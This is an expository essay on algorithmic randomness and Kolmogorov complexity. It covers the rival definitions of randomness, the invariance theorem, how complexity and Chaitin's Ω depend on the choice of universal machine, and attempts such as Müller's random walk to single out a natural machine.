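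Brattka, Miller and Nies proved that a number is computably random exactly when every computable function that never decreases has a derivative at that number. The link to randomness comes from treating slopes as the results of bets. Each string s corresponds to the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits begin with s. For a function f that never decreases, let d(s) be its average slope over this interval. The slope over an interval is the average of the slopes over its two halves, so d is a martingale, and d(s) can be read as a player's capital after betting on the digits of s. If f is computable, d is computable too. Wherever the slopes grow without limit, the player wins and f has no derivative.

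Functions that go both up and down lead to a different class. Examining such a function at finer steps can only reveal more movement, so a program can approximate the total movement from below but can't in general calculate it. The corresponding martingale is c.e., and the Martin-Löf random numbers are the points at which every computable function of bounded variation has a derivative. If we also require that a program can calculate the total movement and that the function is absolutely continuous (roughly, that it does not concentrate its movement on a null set), we get the Schnorr random numbers.

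Similar results exist outside the theory of derivatives. In *Algorithmic randomness and Bayesian convergence*, Zaffora Blando (2021) describes work with Simon Huttegger and Sean Walsh on theorems that a Bayesian's beliefs almost surely converge to the truth. They ask which data sequences guarantee convergence when the beliefs are computable.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this situation with pluralism about logical consequence, the view that more than one exact relation deserves the name. It also suggests that we can keep some faith in the Martin-Löf–Chaitin thesis because few people would have linked randomness to derivatives in the first place. This is fair, but even if the link is unintuitive, the theorems show that "typical" has no single meaning until we say which functions or beliefs a point must be typical for.

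### Porter's rejection of the thesis

Christopher Porter goes further than the pluralists, because he doesn't think an intuitive conception should be the standard at all. In *Mathematical and Philosophical Perspectives on Algorithmic Randomness* (2012), he distinguishes two roles that a definition can fill. In the resolutory role, it helps to solve problems within a particular theory of probability, as collectives were meant to do for von Mises. In the exemplary role, it has to count certain sequences that exemplify the right properties as random. A definition may fill one role but not the other. In *On Analogues of the Church–Turing Thesis in Algorithmic Randomness* (2016), he rejects the Martin-Löf–Chaitin thesis and its rivals, and proposes judging a definition by whether it captures a notion of "almost everywhere typicality". By that standard, the theorems about derivatives count as evidence.

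Porter has since argued that the agreement between the definitions is no evidence that they capture an intuitive conception either. He describes the equivalence results as cases of "schematic equivalence". We can think of testing, compression and betting as templates, each with a blank for the kind of computation it allows. When we fill the three blanks in matching ways, we get the same class three times. Schnorr randomness shows how this works, since it too has a version with programs:

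| | Tests | Machines | Players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin-Löf random | regions of measure at most 2^-i | all prefix-free machines | c.e. martingales |
| Schnorr random | the same, but a program can calculate each measure | prefix-free machines for which a program can calculate the total weight of all valid programs | computable martingales that win at a computable rate |

The argument from agreement has a serious problem. If the agreement of three accounts were evidence that a class is the right one, it would support Schnorr's class as well as Martin-Löf's, and at most one of them can be right. It would equally support the larger class that Barmpalias and Downey studied, which contains the sequences that do not fail any test by a computable deadline. The agreement does support the claim that the three templates are closely related, and the proofs explain why.

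### Were the routes independent?

Agreement between definitions is weak evidence if they were not developed independently, and the history is mixed. Schnorr set out to restate Martin-Löf's definition, and of the two kinds of martingale he considered, only the c.e. ones gave an equivalent definition. To that extent, the agreement came from choosing the version that agrees. Chaitin's definition is the best example of an independent one, since he learned only afterwards that it picked out the same sequences as Martin-Löf's.

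Logicians also adjusted the definition of a computable function. The functions that Kurt Gödel used in 1931, now called primitive recursive, leave out some functions that everybody agreed could be calculated by hand. Logicians widened the definition because of these clear counterexamples. Ville's sequence was a similar counterexample to Church's definition of randomness. No comparable example shows that computable martingales are too weak and c.e. ones are right. The sequences that Liu and Meng describe may come closest, although Schnorr could reply that he would call them random.

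The proofs also work because the three accounts share certain ingredients, including the probability of a string under fair tosses. So if we replace the fair coin with another computable source, we have to change all three definitions together. For compression, we then compare K(x) with -log of the probability of x instead of with the length of x.

Suppose, to adapt an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a source produces 000… with probability 1/2 and otherwise tosses a fair coin. The sequence 000… passes every test, because any region that contains it has measure at least 1/2. It cannot be compressed, because its initial segments have probability at least 1/2, which leaves at most one bit to save. A player who bets on it at fair odds can at most double her money. All three accounts therefore count 000… as random relative to this source, though no sequence is more regular.

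The sequence 000… is a typical output of this source, which produces it half the time, and accepting this is better than excluding such sources. The three accounts agree about typicality relative to a source, and for a fair coin the typical sequences also happen to be disorderly. Changing the source makes only a limited difference, because Levin and Kautz proved that if a sequence is random relative to some computable source and is not itself computable, then it carries the same information as some sequence that is Martin-Löf random for the fair coin, in the sense that one can compute each from the other.

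### What small changes do

Almost any reasonable change to the definition of computability leaves the set of computable functions the same. A Turing machine can't compute any new functions if it is given a second tape or allowed to guess. Coin tosses don't add any either, because if a program that tosses coins computes a particular function with positive probability, then some program without coins computes it too.

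Martin-Löf randomness also does not change if the player may toss coins. Let X be Martin-Löf random and let Y be the sequence of her tosses. With probability one, Y is random relative to X. By van Lambalgen's theorem, the sequence that interleaves X and Y is then random, and therefore X is random relative to Y, so the tosses do not help her.

Computable players do gain something from tossing coins. Bienvenu and colleagues, in their paper on probabilistic gamblers, construct a sequence on which no program that bets in order can succeed, even if we allow programs that get stuck on other sequences. Yet some player who tosses coins has a positive probability of winning on it. Her advantage depends on the chance that she gets stuck. If she completes her calculations with probability one, we can average her capital over all tosses to get an ordinary computable martingale that does as well. This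 result weakens the case for computable randomness as the exact form of unpredictability, since a real gambler can toss a coin.

Other changes do affect Martin-Löf randomness. Schnorr's condition on the measures of the regions enlarges the class of random sequences. Requiring only that the measures shrink to zero, at some unknown speed, makes the class smaller. The smaller class excludes Chaitin's Ω, the probability that a universal prefix-free machine halts when we feed it random bits. The binary digits of Ω form a Martin-Löf random sequence, but a program can approximate Ω from below, and the approximations define regions that close in on Ω alone. Someone who thinks that no program should be able to close in on a random sequence in this way will find Martin-Löf's definition too generous, whereas Schnorr found it too strict.

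The analogy with the Church–Turing thesis fails here because randomness, unlike computability, has several natural boundaries, each with its own supporters and theorems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts it in favour of Martin-Löf randomness that the Martin-Löf random sequences are a proper subset of the Schnorr random ones, but by that standard the stricter definition that excludes Ω would be even better.

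### The definition by Carnap's criteria

Applying Carnap's criteria is more useful in this dispute than asking which definition is correct, because the criteria let us compare definitions by degrees. All the candidates are equally exact. On similarity, Martin-Löf randomness does well as an account of typicality. It excludes Ville's sequence, the sequences whose odd-numbered and even-numbered terms compute one another, and those that satisfy Liu and Meng's equations. It does less well as an account of unpredictability, because c.e. martingales don't correspond to anything a gambler could do.

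The clearest advantage of Martin-Löf randomness is its fruitfulness. It has a universal test, it satisfies van Lambalgen's theorem in its original form, and it doesn't depend on whether players have coins. The agreement between the three accounts also makes it fruitful, because mathematicians can prove a theorem using whichever account makes the proof easiest and then use it in the others. Recent work also applies the definition to physics. Physicists often explain what we observe by saying that our world is typical, but probability theory alone doesn't define typicality for a single world. *Algorithmic Randomness and Physical Typicality* (2026) proposes a law that excludes exactly the worlds that are not Martin-Löf random relative to a given measure. One application is Bohmian mechanics, a version of quantum theory in which particles always have definite positions. Physicists have never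 settled whether its postulate about the distribution of those positions is a law, a rule for rational belief or a definition of typicality.

Schnorr's definitions are fruitful in their own areas, as the theorems about derivatives show, and a theory of what gamblers can achieve would do better to start from computable players, perhaps ones who can toss coins. For the general question of which sequences a fair coin could typically produce, Martin-Löf's definition seems to me the best available, because of the theorems it supports and the sequences it excludes. Those reasons would be nearly as strong if nobody had found three equivalent ways to describe it.

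## What survives a change of universal machine and what does not

Tests and betting strategies are defined only in terms of what programs can list or approximate, which is the same in every programming language. Compression is measured by K(x), which depends on a universal machine, and we can choose any such machine. A theorem limits the effect of this choice. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff report that Solomonoff argued for the theorem informally in 1964, and that Kolmogorov in 1965 and Chaitin in 1966 arrived at it independently.

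### The invariance theorem

Let U and V be universal prefix-free machines, and let K_U(x) and K_V(x) be the complexity of a string x on each. By the invariance theorem, there is a constant c such that K_U(x) and K_V(x) differ by at most c for every x.

Bédard (2025) gives a full proof in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*. A program can list all prefix-free machines as T_1, T_2, T_3, .... Suppose U reads a header that gives a number i, then runs T_i on the rest of the input. The header consists of a 1 for every binary digit of i, then a 0, then i itself in binary, so U can detect where the header ends. If i has L binary digits, the header is 2L + 1 bits long.

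V is somewhere on this list. Putting V's header in front of the shortest program for x on V gives a program for x on U, so K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) + 2L + 1. If V is machine number 1,000,000, which has 20 binary digits, its header takes 41 bits, whatever x is. Exchanging U and V gives a bound in the other direction, and the length of the longer header can serve as c, the translation constant.

The header is in effect an interpreter, such as a LISP program that runs Python programs. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004) explains that an "additive constant" in this field always means the length of a fixed program like this one, and that this length doesn't depend on any variable in the formula.

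The theorem requires slightly more than the ability to run every program. Bédard describes a machine that can imitate any other but accepts the other machine's program only as a row of 1s whose length encodes it. A 20-bit program becomes a row of more than a million 1s, and no constant bounds the extra length across all programs. From here on, "universal machine" means one that can imitate any other by reading a fixed header followed by the other machine's program unchanged.

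### A million random bits for the price of one

Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, shows how large the translation constant can be. Toss a coin a million times and call the resulting string s. Take an ordinary universal machine U and build a new machine V that works as follows:

- If the input is 0, V prints s.
- If the input is 1 followed by a program p, V does whatever U does on p.

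V is universal because it can do everything U can after reading a 1. The complexity of s on U is almost certainly about a million, since the chance that a string of coin tosses can be shortened by more than 100 bits is less than 2^-100. Its complexity on V is 1, and the complexity of every other string is exactly one bit greater on V than on U.

V imitates U with a one-bit header, but U needs a header of about a million bits to imitate V. A much shorter header would not work, because that header followed by a 0 would be a short program for s on U, and none exists. Müller tried to use this kind of difference to identify unnatural machines and remove the dependence on the machine, but proved that his method fails for the set of all universal machines.

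With a billion tosses the constant would be about a billion, so it can be arbitrarily large. V could also hold a table of 1,024 such strings and use ten further bits to choose among them, giving each an 11-bit program. But it could not do this for many more strings because, by Kraft's inequality, at most 2,048 strings can have programs of 11 bits or fewer on any prefix-free machine.

Switching from U to V also changes probabilities. Solomonoff's universal prior assigns to each string the probability that a universal machine prints it when fed random bits. For s, this probability is about 2^-1,000,000 on U and more than 1/2 on V.

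A claim about complexity is independent of the machine only if adding or subtracting a fixed number of bits can't make it false:

| Claim | On another universal machine |
|---|---|
| An infinite sequence is random | still true |
| K/n tends to 0.811 along an infinite sequence | still true |
| The halting probability Ω is random | still true, though the digits of Ω change |
| Fewer than one string in 1,024 of a given length can be shortened by more than ten bits | still true |
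| A particular string has complexity 500 | may be false |
| One string is simpler than another | may be false |
| A particular finite string is random | may be false |
| After a few observations, the next bit is probably a 1 | may be false |

### Infinite sequences and rates

Suppose that on U the shortest program for the first n bits of a sequence is always at least n - 5 bits long, and that the translation constant is a million. On V, the shortest program is then always at least n - 1,000,005 bits long. The sequence is incompressible on both machines, because incompressibility requires only that one constant work for every n. As Landsman (2026) puts it in *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy*, the value of the constant depends on the machine but its existence does not.

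A random sequence can look highly regular at first on Müller's machine V. If the sequence begins with s, V can print its first million bits from a one-bit program. Printing the first million and one bits takes a program of about a million bits, because V can print s only as a complete output. Another machine might let programs use s as a building block, which would also shorten the programs for longer prefixes, but only by about a million bits, however long the prefix.

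In the limit, the compression rate K/n does not depend on the machine, for a similar reason. The rates that two machines give for the first n bits differ by at most c/n, where c is the translation constant, and this bound tends to zero. Landsman cites a theorem that K/n tends to the entropy of the source if the sequence is random relative to a coin whose bias is computable. For a coin that lands 1 with probability 3/4, the limit is therefore about 0.811 bits per toss on every machine. If c is a million, the two rates could differ by as much as 1 after a million tosses, but by no more than 0.001 after a billion.

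As strings get longer, only their complexity rates (complexity divided by length) have to converge between two universal machines. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) misleadingly describes the complexities as converging in the limit. On Müller's two machines, the complexities differ by exactly one bit for every string except s, however long the string.

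### A different Ω for every machine

Each halting program of length k contributes 2^-k to Chaitin's halting probability Ω, so the value of Ω depends on the universal machine, but its digits are random for every universal machine.

Suppose we know the first n binary digits of Ω. We run all programs side by side and add 2^-k whenever a program of length k halts, until the total reaches the number formed by those n digits. The programs still running can add less than 2^-n in total, so no other program of length n or less will ever halt. We then collect the outputs of all the halted programs of length at most n and print the first string that isn't among them. This string has complexity greater than n, but we computed it from n digits of Ω and a fixed set of instructions. So no program for those digits can be shorter than n by more than a constant.

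Müller's V has a halting probability of 1/2 + Ω/2, where Ω is the halting probability of U. In binary, V's halting probability is a 1 followed by the digits of Ω. A machine that halts only on programs for U with a particular 1,000-bit header in front has a halting probability that begins with 1,000 zeros, but both numbers are still random.

The machine also partly determines what mathematicians can prove about these digits. Landsman reports a theorem by Chaitin that a consistent theory such as standard set theory can establish only finitely many digits of any random sequence. We know 1,000 digits of the halting probability for the machine with the long header, but Landsman also cites a result that for some universal machine nobody can know even one.

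Downey and colleagues point out that we should therefore speak of "a" halting probability. The halting problem also depends on how programs are numbered, but logicians still call it "the" halting problem because a theorem of Myhill's shows that all its versions are essentially the same. Robert Solovay looked for a similar result for Ω. He compared numbers by how fast a program can approach them from below. Roughly, α dominates β if a program can turn approximations to α into approximations to β whose errors are larger by at most a constant factor. Each version of Ω dominates every number that a program can approximate from below.

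Antonín Kučera and Theodore Slaman proved that every random number α that a program can approximate from below also dominates every other such number β. For each n, we build a region R_n. When the approximation to β rises, we add to R_n an interval that starts at the current approximation to α and is 2^-n times as long as the rise. Once the approximation to α has left that interval, we add another in the same way if the approximation to β has risen in the meantime. The intervals in R_n have total length at most 2^-n, so the regions form a Martin-Löf test. Since α is random, it lies outside some R_n. For that n, the approximation to α passes every interval, so it rises by at least 2^-n times as much as the approximation to β. The remaining error in β is then at most about 2^n times the remaining error in α, so α dominates β.

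Cristian Calude and colleagues had already proved that any number α that dominates Ω in this way, and that a program can approximate from below, is the halting probability of a universal machine. Downey and colleagues give a short proof. For a large enough c, they build a machine that has halting probability α + 2^-c(1 - Ω) and halts on some program of length c. They then replace that program with a copy of U, using its c bits as a header for each of U's programs. This subtracts 2^-c from the halting probability and adds 2^-c × Ω, which leaves exactly α.

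Together, the two theorems show that the versions of Ω are exactly the random numbers between 0 and 1 that a program can approximate from below. This description does not depend on the choice of universal machine. By a lemma of Solovay's, the complexity of the first n digits is also the same for every version, up to a constant. But Downey and colleagues conclude from a theorem of Yu and Ding that there is no natural, uniform way to get the digits of one version from those of another.

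### Finite strings

The claims in the lower half of the table fail because the translation constant may exceed the length of a finite string. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff quote Kolmogorov's view that "reasonable" machines should give estimates that agree to within hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. A few hundred bits hardly matter for the text of *War and Peace*, but they would outweigh any difference between two 18-bit strings. *LT^2C^2* (2013), which proposes a language for describing short sequences, treats the choice of machine as a fundamental problem because, for any given sequence, some machine gives that sequence the lowest possible complexity.

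Changing the universal machine can easily reverse which of two strings is more complex. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) contrasts repetitions of 01, which have short descriptions, with the string 011001011010110101, which may have none much shorter than itself. This string is 18 bits long, as are nine repetitions of 01. Suppose that on some universal machine U the regular string has complexity 15 and the irregular one 22. Let V run the same programs as U, but print the irregular string whenever U would print the regular one, and vice versa. On V, the regular string has complexity 22 and the irregular one 15, and every other string has the same complexity as on U.

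Müller describes such an exchange as renaming the objects that the strings stand for. Unlike the machines in the million-bit example, U and V can imitate each other equally easily. The header that makes U swap the two strings also makes V swap them, and this second swap undoes the first, so V behaves like U.

Changing the universal machine can reverse the order of complexity for whole families of strings. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a hypothetical universal machine on which a row of n 0s is more complex than any other string of length n. To get this order for n = 500, given a universal machine U, let V accept a 0 followed by any program for U whose output contains a 1, and also 1,000 1s followed by any program for U. On V, a row of 500 0s has complexity above 1,000 bits. Any other string of length 500 has complexity at most about 520 bits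 plus the length of U's instructions for printing a string, so it is simpler than the row of 0s if those instructions are reasonably short. V doesn't give this order for all n, because a row of a million 0s needs little more than 1,000 bits, while most strings of that length need about a million.

Greater length doesn't always restore the original ranking. If the rule is changed so that the short header works only for outputs that begin with a 1, every string that begins with a 0 is 1,000 bits more complex on V than on U, and every string that begins with a 1 is one bit more complex. Flipping every bit of a string barely changes its complexity on U, since a short program can do the conversion. On V, whichever of the two strings begins with a 1 is simpler by nearly 1,000 bits, even if both are a billion bits long. The opposite rule would reverse the ranking of every such pair. We can be sure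 that a ranking will survive a change from U to V only if the two complexities differ by more than the combined length of the headers that U and V use to imitate each other.

Whether a finite string is random also depends on the machine. Landsman calls a string of length n c-random on a machine if its complexity on that machine is at least n - c. The string s is, with overwhelming probability, 100-random on U, but it is far from 100-random on V. Nearly all strings are 100-random on each machine, so changing the machine changes which strings count as random but hardly affects how many do.

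This matters less to a statistician who fixes the machine before seeing the data, just as she must fix a critical region before the coin is tossed. If she had chosen V in advance and the tosses had then produced s, she would have been right to reject the hypothesis that the coin was fair. V is a problem in Müller's example because he builds it after seeing s.

Predictions from little data have the same weakness. Solomonoff's method predicts the next bit by comparing the probabilities that a machine fed random bits prints each of the two possible continuations of the data. Suppose that when the input to a machine V starts with a 0, V copies the rest of the input to the output, so it prints fair coin tosses. When the input starts with 1,000 1s, V then behaves like an ordinary machine U. If the data are 900 1s in a row, V produces them by copying with probability 2^-901 and by running U with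 probability at most 2^-1000. Copying is therefore by far the likelier explanation, and the forecast for the next bit is almost exactly one half. With any reasonable choice of U, we would have expected another 1 long before this point if we had used U instead of V. After 1,100 1s, V's forecast is practically the same as U's, provided that U has a program of about 20 bits that prints 1s forever.

The total harm is limited. If we penalize each forecast by -log₂ of the probability it gave to the bit that came next, V's total penalty never exceeds U's by more than 1,000 bits, however long the data. This is because V gives any data at least 2^-1000 times the probability that U gives them. "Little data" therefore means data that carry less evidence than the translation constant, which can be a thousand bits or a billion.

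### Why the equivalence theorems do not settle finite cases

An infinite sequence satisfies the Levin–Schnorr condition if there is a constant c such that, for every n, its first n bits have complexity K of at least n − c. This is restrictive because the same c has to work for every n. A single string of length n always satisfies the condition, since we can take c = n. To say anything about a finite string we therefore have to choose c, and the theorem does not determine its value. Adding a million to c does not change which infinite sequences are random, but it makes every string of up to a million bits count as random.

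Replacing compression with tests would not avoid an arbitrary choice, because Martin-Löf's universal test shifts the i-th test on its list by i levels, and the list can be in any order. Consider a test whose first million regions contain only the sequences that begin with s, and whose later regions are empty. It is a valid test, since those sequences have measure 2^-1,000,000. If it comes first on the list, s fails the universal test at level 999,999, but if it comes in place 1,000,000, the shift skips all its nonempty regions and it adds no evidence against s.

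## Can one universal machine be singled out as natural?

Only a machine built for the purpose would make a million random bits simple or a row of 0s complex. If the machines people choose for other reasons agree closely, the choice among them may matter little in practice. Bédard, for example, calls Kolmogorov complexity universal because any universal computer gives roughly the same value. Others have tried to derive a preferred machine mathematically, or have accepted that the choice is a matter of judgment.

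### How long actual interpreters are

Kolmogorov expected agreement to within hundreds of bits, but Levin thought this might not be close enough, because many formulas have complexity in an exponent, where a difference of ten bits changes the result by a factor of a thousand. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) quotes his view that a practically acceptable constant is then tens of bits. Levin proposed a specific construction that he expected to come within a few hundred bits of other natural machines, and perhaps within several tens. He added that getting down to a few bits would require a very explicit definition of "natural". As far as Bauwens and colleagues know, nobody has used his machine since.

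The best measurements come from very small languages. Tromp (2006), in *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic*, starts from the lambda calculus, a notation in which every program and every piece of data is a function. He writes it in bits, with 00 for "a function whose body is", 01 for "apply the next item to the one after it", and a row of 1s ending in a 0 for a variable. The function that returns its input unchanged is 0010. Combinatory logic is even sparser, since it builds every program out of two fixed functions, S and K. Tromp wrote interpreters for both languages and compared them with others:

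| Interpreter written in | Language it interprets | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| binary lambda calculus | combinatory logic | 124 |
| binary lambda calculus | binary lambda calculus | 210 |
| combinatory logic | combinatory logic | 263 |
| Brainfuck, a language with eight instructions | Brainfuck | 1,269 |
| Roger Penrose's code for Turing machines | the same code | 5,495 |

Most of these figures are lengths of self-interpreters, which indicate how economical a language is. They are not translation constants, because a language needs no header to run its own programs. The 124-bit interpreter, however, runs combinatory logic programs in binary lambda calculus. With the few extra bits it needs to run on its own, it is about 130 bits long, so no string is more than about 130 bits more complex in binary lambda calculus than in combinatory logic.

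The length of an interpreter also depends heavily on the language it is written in. Tromp later wrote one for binary lambda calculus in C and entered it in the IOCCC, a contest for deliberately obscure C programs. It takes 650 bytes, or 5,200 bits, while the same universal machine written in its own language takes 232 bits. These figures are only upper bounds, because nobody can compute the length of the shortest interpreter. Tromp's first translation of his 124-bit program into combinatory logic took 536 bits, and better translation methods reduced it to 263.

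Bauwens and colleagues offer a rough analogy from ordinary programming languages. On old 8-bit computers, an interpreter for a language like Pascal could fit into several kilobytes, which suggests constants between 10,000 and 100,000 bits. Kolmogorov had hoped to avoid constants in this range.

A 130-bit difference between machines can change a conclusion. Bauwens and colleagues describe a way to judge evidence against a hypothesis after seeing the data. They multiply the probability of an event of complexity C by 2^C, to allow for the roughly 2^C events that are at least as simple and would have seemed as striking. Smaller values mean stronger evidence. An event of complexity 100 and probability 2^-1000 gets the value 2^-900, while an event of complexity 1,000 and probability 2^-2000 gets 2^-1000, so the second is stronger evidence. If another machine adds 130 bits to the complexity of the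 second event and none to that of the first, the second value rises to 2^-870 and the first event becomes the stronger evidence. Bauwens and colleagues see no practical hope of using these values as a standard of statistical proof in court. They mention that a large language model's probabilities might serve instead, but then people would have to agree on which model to use.

### Hutter's short-compiler criterion

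Marcus Hutter proposed in 2005 that we accept a universal machine only if some reference machine has a short interpreter for it. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality (2015)* adds that we could require the universal machine to have a short interpreter for the reference machine. The aim is to exclude machines on which very complicated things have very short programs.

This criterion works if the reference machine is ordinary. With an ordinary machine U as the reference, Müller's machine V, which has a million random bits built in, fails because U needs a header of about a million bits to imitate it. But if V is the reference, V passes and U fails the two-way version of the test, because U still needs that long header to imitate V. The criterion picks out a group of machines that can imitate one another with short headers, and the reference machine determines which group. The 2015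 paper also objects that the criterion only moves the choice to the reference machine.

The criterion also admits machines that rank the complexity of short strings differently, such as the pair that rank a regular 18-bit string and an irregular one in opposite orders. Each machine in this pair can simulate the other with a short interpreter.

A table of the shortest known interpreters, in both directions, between independently designed languages would show how closely those languages agree on complexity. If every entry were below a few hundred bits, the constant would hardly matter for a text as long as *War and Peace*, but the 5,200 bits for C and the estimate for Pascal suggest that many entries would be larger. Such a table could not help with strings of 18 bits.

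### What convergence guarantees

The stronger defence of the universal prior concerns prediction, where a bad choice of machine does limited harm. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) says that choosing a machine amounts to choosing an encoding scheme, and argues that Solomonoff's theory can claim to have solved the problem of formalizing optimal inductive inference.

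Suppose that on some machine a program of k bits prints an infinite sequence. When fed random bits, that machine prints every initial segment of the sequence with probability at least 2^-k. These probabilities define the machine's prior. Whenever the prior gives the true next bit a probability of 1/2 or less, the probability of the segment so far at least halves. This can happen at most k times, so the prior makes at most k errors. Another machine needs at most k + c bits for the sequence, where c is the translation constant, so its prior makes at most k + c errors. Leike (2016) points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that changing the machine changes the number of errors only by a constant.

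Solomonoff proved a similar bound for data that involve chance. Suppose a k-bit header makes the machine turn fair coin tosses into data from the true source. As with two universal machines, the prior's total logarithmic penalty then exceeds the true source's by at most k bits. If the prior's probability for the next bit is off by e, the expected extra penalty for that bit is at least about 2.9 × e² bits, so the expected sum of the squared errors is at most about 0.35 × k.

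For k = 100, forecasts are off by 0.1 or more on at most about 3,500 tosses on average. Adding 130 bits raises this limit to about 8,000 tosses, and adding 100,000 bits raises it to about 3.5 million. These are upper limits, and a prior may do much better, but they show that "eventually" can mean very different numbers of tosses.

Universal priors also converge to each other. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, explains this with a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. If two priors assign probability zero to exactly the same events, their largest disagreement about any event tends to zero as they receive the same data, except on a set of sequences to which both assign probability zero. Any two universal priors meet this condition, because each gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability the other gives it.

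Hutter and Andrej Muchnik proved that the forecasts of some universal priors fail to converge to the true probabilities even on certain sequences that are Martin-Löf random relative to the source, and so typical of it. The sequences on which convergence fails still form a null set. Neth regards such exceptions as a feature of Bayesian convergence theorems in general, and it would be strange to hold them against Solomonoff's theory alone.

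The more serious limitation is that these results leave open when the errors will happen. Neth applies this to Nelson Goodman's riddle of the grue emeralds, where "grue" means green if already observed and blue otherwise. Every emerald seen so far fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well.

Let 0 stand for green and 1 for blue, and suppose that on some machine the program for "0s up to place 10,000, then 1s" has 20 bits, while the program for "0s forever" has 40. Both hypotheses fit the first 10,000 0s, so the odds between them are still about a million to one that the next term is a 1. If it turns out to be a 0, the wrong hypothesis is ruled out, and the prior has made one of its 40 possible errors. One error matters little over an infinite sequence, but that is no help to someone who has to act on the forecast for place 10,001. So convergence answers the objection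 that the choice of machine matters forever, but it does not settle which machine to use for a forecast now.

### Deriving the machine from the machines

Adopting Solomonoff's definition of a universal machine instead of Kolmogorov's does not narrow the choice of complexity function. Solomonoff required that a universal machine imitate any other through a fixed header, while Kolmogorov required only that no other machine give complexities smaller by more than a constant. Bauwens and colleagues prove that for every machine that meets Kolmogorov's condition, some machine that meets Solomonoff's gives every string exactly the same complexity.

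For plain complexity, the proof reassigns all programs that begin with d 0s, for some fixed d. Such a program is compressible, because we can state d in about 2 log d bits instead of writing out the 0s. If d is large enough, the program is therefore never the shortest one for its output. This lets us use these programs to run an ordinary universal machine without changing any complexity.

*Algorithmic information and simplicity in statistical physics* uses a requirement on averages instead. It calls a universal computer optimal if, for a wide class of lists of states and their probabilities, the average information needed to pick out a state from its list is as small as possible. This doesn't determine the information needed for each individual state, because swapping the programs of two equally probable states leaves the average unchanged.

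Müller's attempt is more ambitious because it compares all universal machines at once. He observes that unnatural machines such as V are hard for other machines to simulate, so a random walk from machine to machine should spend most of its time at natural ones.

Each step of this walk feeds the current machine one more bit of input. After reading that bit, the machine behaves on the rest of its input like some other machine, and the walk moves there. At least one of the two machines reachable by a 0 or a 1 is universal. If both are, a coin toss decides between them, and otherwise the walk goes to the universal one. If every machine had a fixed long-run share of the visits, with the shares adding up to 1, we could use the shares as weights. The probability of a string would then be the weighted average of its probabilities on all universal machines, and no machine would have a special role.

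Müller proved that no such shares exist, by constructing a family of machines that the walk may never leave. The machine M_1 reads its input in blocks of one bit, two bits, three bits and so on. If a block consists entirely of 0s, it runs U on the rest of the input. Otherwise it goes on to the next block. After one block that isn't all 0s, M_1 becomes M_2, which starts with the block of two bits, and after another it becomes M_3. Each of these machines is universal, because M_i runs U on whatever follows i initial 0s.

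M_i becomes M_(i+1) unless its next i bits are all 0s, so this happens with probability 1 - 2^-i. The probability that the walk passes through the whole family without ever getting back to U is

1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × … ≈ 0.29.

A walk that starts at M_1 therefore has at least a 29 percent chance of never returning. Every universal machine can reach every other, so a walk from any of them also has some chance of never returning, and each machine's long-run share is zero. Müller compares M_1 to a computer virus because each machine in the family mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

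He also found smaller sets of machines for which the walk does settle down. To build one, he chooses a string u, say of eight bits, and changes every machine so that whenever u appears in the input, the machine resets and behaves like one fixed machine from then on. Random input keeps producing u, so the walk keeps returning to the fixed machine, which gets at least 1/256 of the visits. But the shares now depend on u and the fixed machine, and the choice of both is arbitrary.

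In any set where the shares exist, machines that can imitate each other using short programs have similar shares. If U and V both belonged to such a set, V's share would be at most twice U's and could be as small as 2^-1,000,000 times U's. The walk therefore does what Müller wanted within a suitable set, but how to choose that set is unsolved.

### Renaming the outputs

Müller argues more generally that relabelling leaves an ambiguity that no method can remove. Let σ be a computable permutation of the strings, and suppose we replace every machine in a set with one that does the same calculation and then applies σ to the output. A bit that turned machine C into machine D now turns the new version of C into the new version of D. The walk is therefore identical, and each new machine gets the same share of visits as its original. But σ(s) now has the probability that s had before. So any set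 of machines that looks natural on these grounds has a counterpart that looks equally natural and ranks the strings differently.

If we use all universal machines instead of a smaller set, relabelling gives back the same set rather than a rival. Every string would then need the same probability as infinitely many others, so all the probabilities would have to be zero. This gives a second proof that the walk has no stationary distribution.

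Müller illustrates the point with a box of gas. To assign a complexity to its exact state, we must first write the state as a string. We can list all the positions and then all the velocities, or the reverse, or use a different number format. Any two such encodings differ by a rearrangement of the strings, so we have the same freedom whether we fix the encoding and choose a machine or fix the machine and choose an encoding. He concludes that every attempt to eliminate the constants must fail.

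The proof covers methods that consider only how machines imitate one another, since relabelling leaves those relations unchanged. A method that used something else, such as the physical resources needed to build a machine, could distinguish a machine from its relabelled version. Its defenders would have to explain why a machine that takes fewer resources to build should be a better guide to what is simple. We could also allow only simple rearrangements, such as listing velocities before positions, which have short programs and change complexities only slightly. But we would again need a machine to define "simple". To refute Müller's broader conclusion, someone would have to find a criterion that relabelling does change and that people who prefer different machines all accept.

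### Counting the outputs of small machines

Another approach uses an experiment instead of arguing for a particular machine. For a universal prefix-free machine fed random bits, K(x) is within a constant of -log P(x), where P(x) is the probability that the machine prints x. In the experiment, as Bauwens and colleagues describe it, we pick a device at random from a natural class, such as all Turing machines with a given number of states, and run it. We then use the frequency of x among the outputs in place of P(x).

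The simplest case, Turing machines with one state running on a tape full of 0s, can be worked out by hand. For each of the two symbols it can read, a machine has six options. It can write a 0 or a 1 and halt, or write a 0 or a 1 and step left or right. That gives 6 × 6 = 36 machines. A machine that steps when it reads a 0 finds another 0 and takes the same step again, forever. The other twelve machines halt, six printing 0 and six printing 1, so each of these strings gets a frequency of 1/2 and an estimated complexity of one bit.

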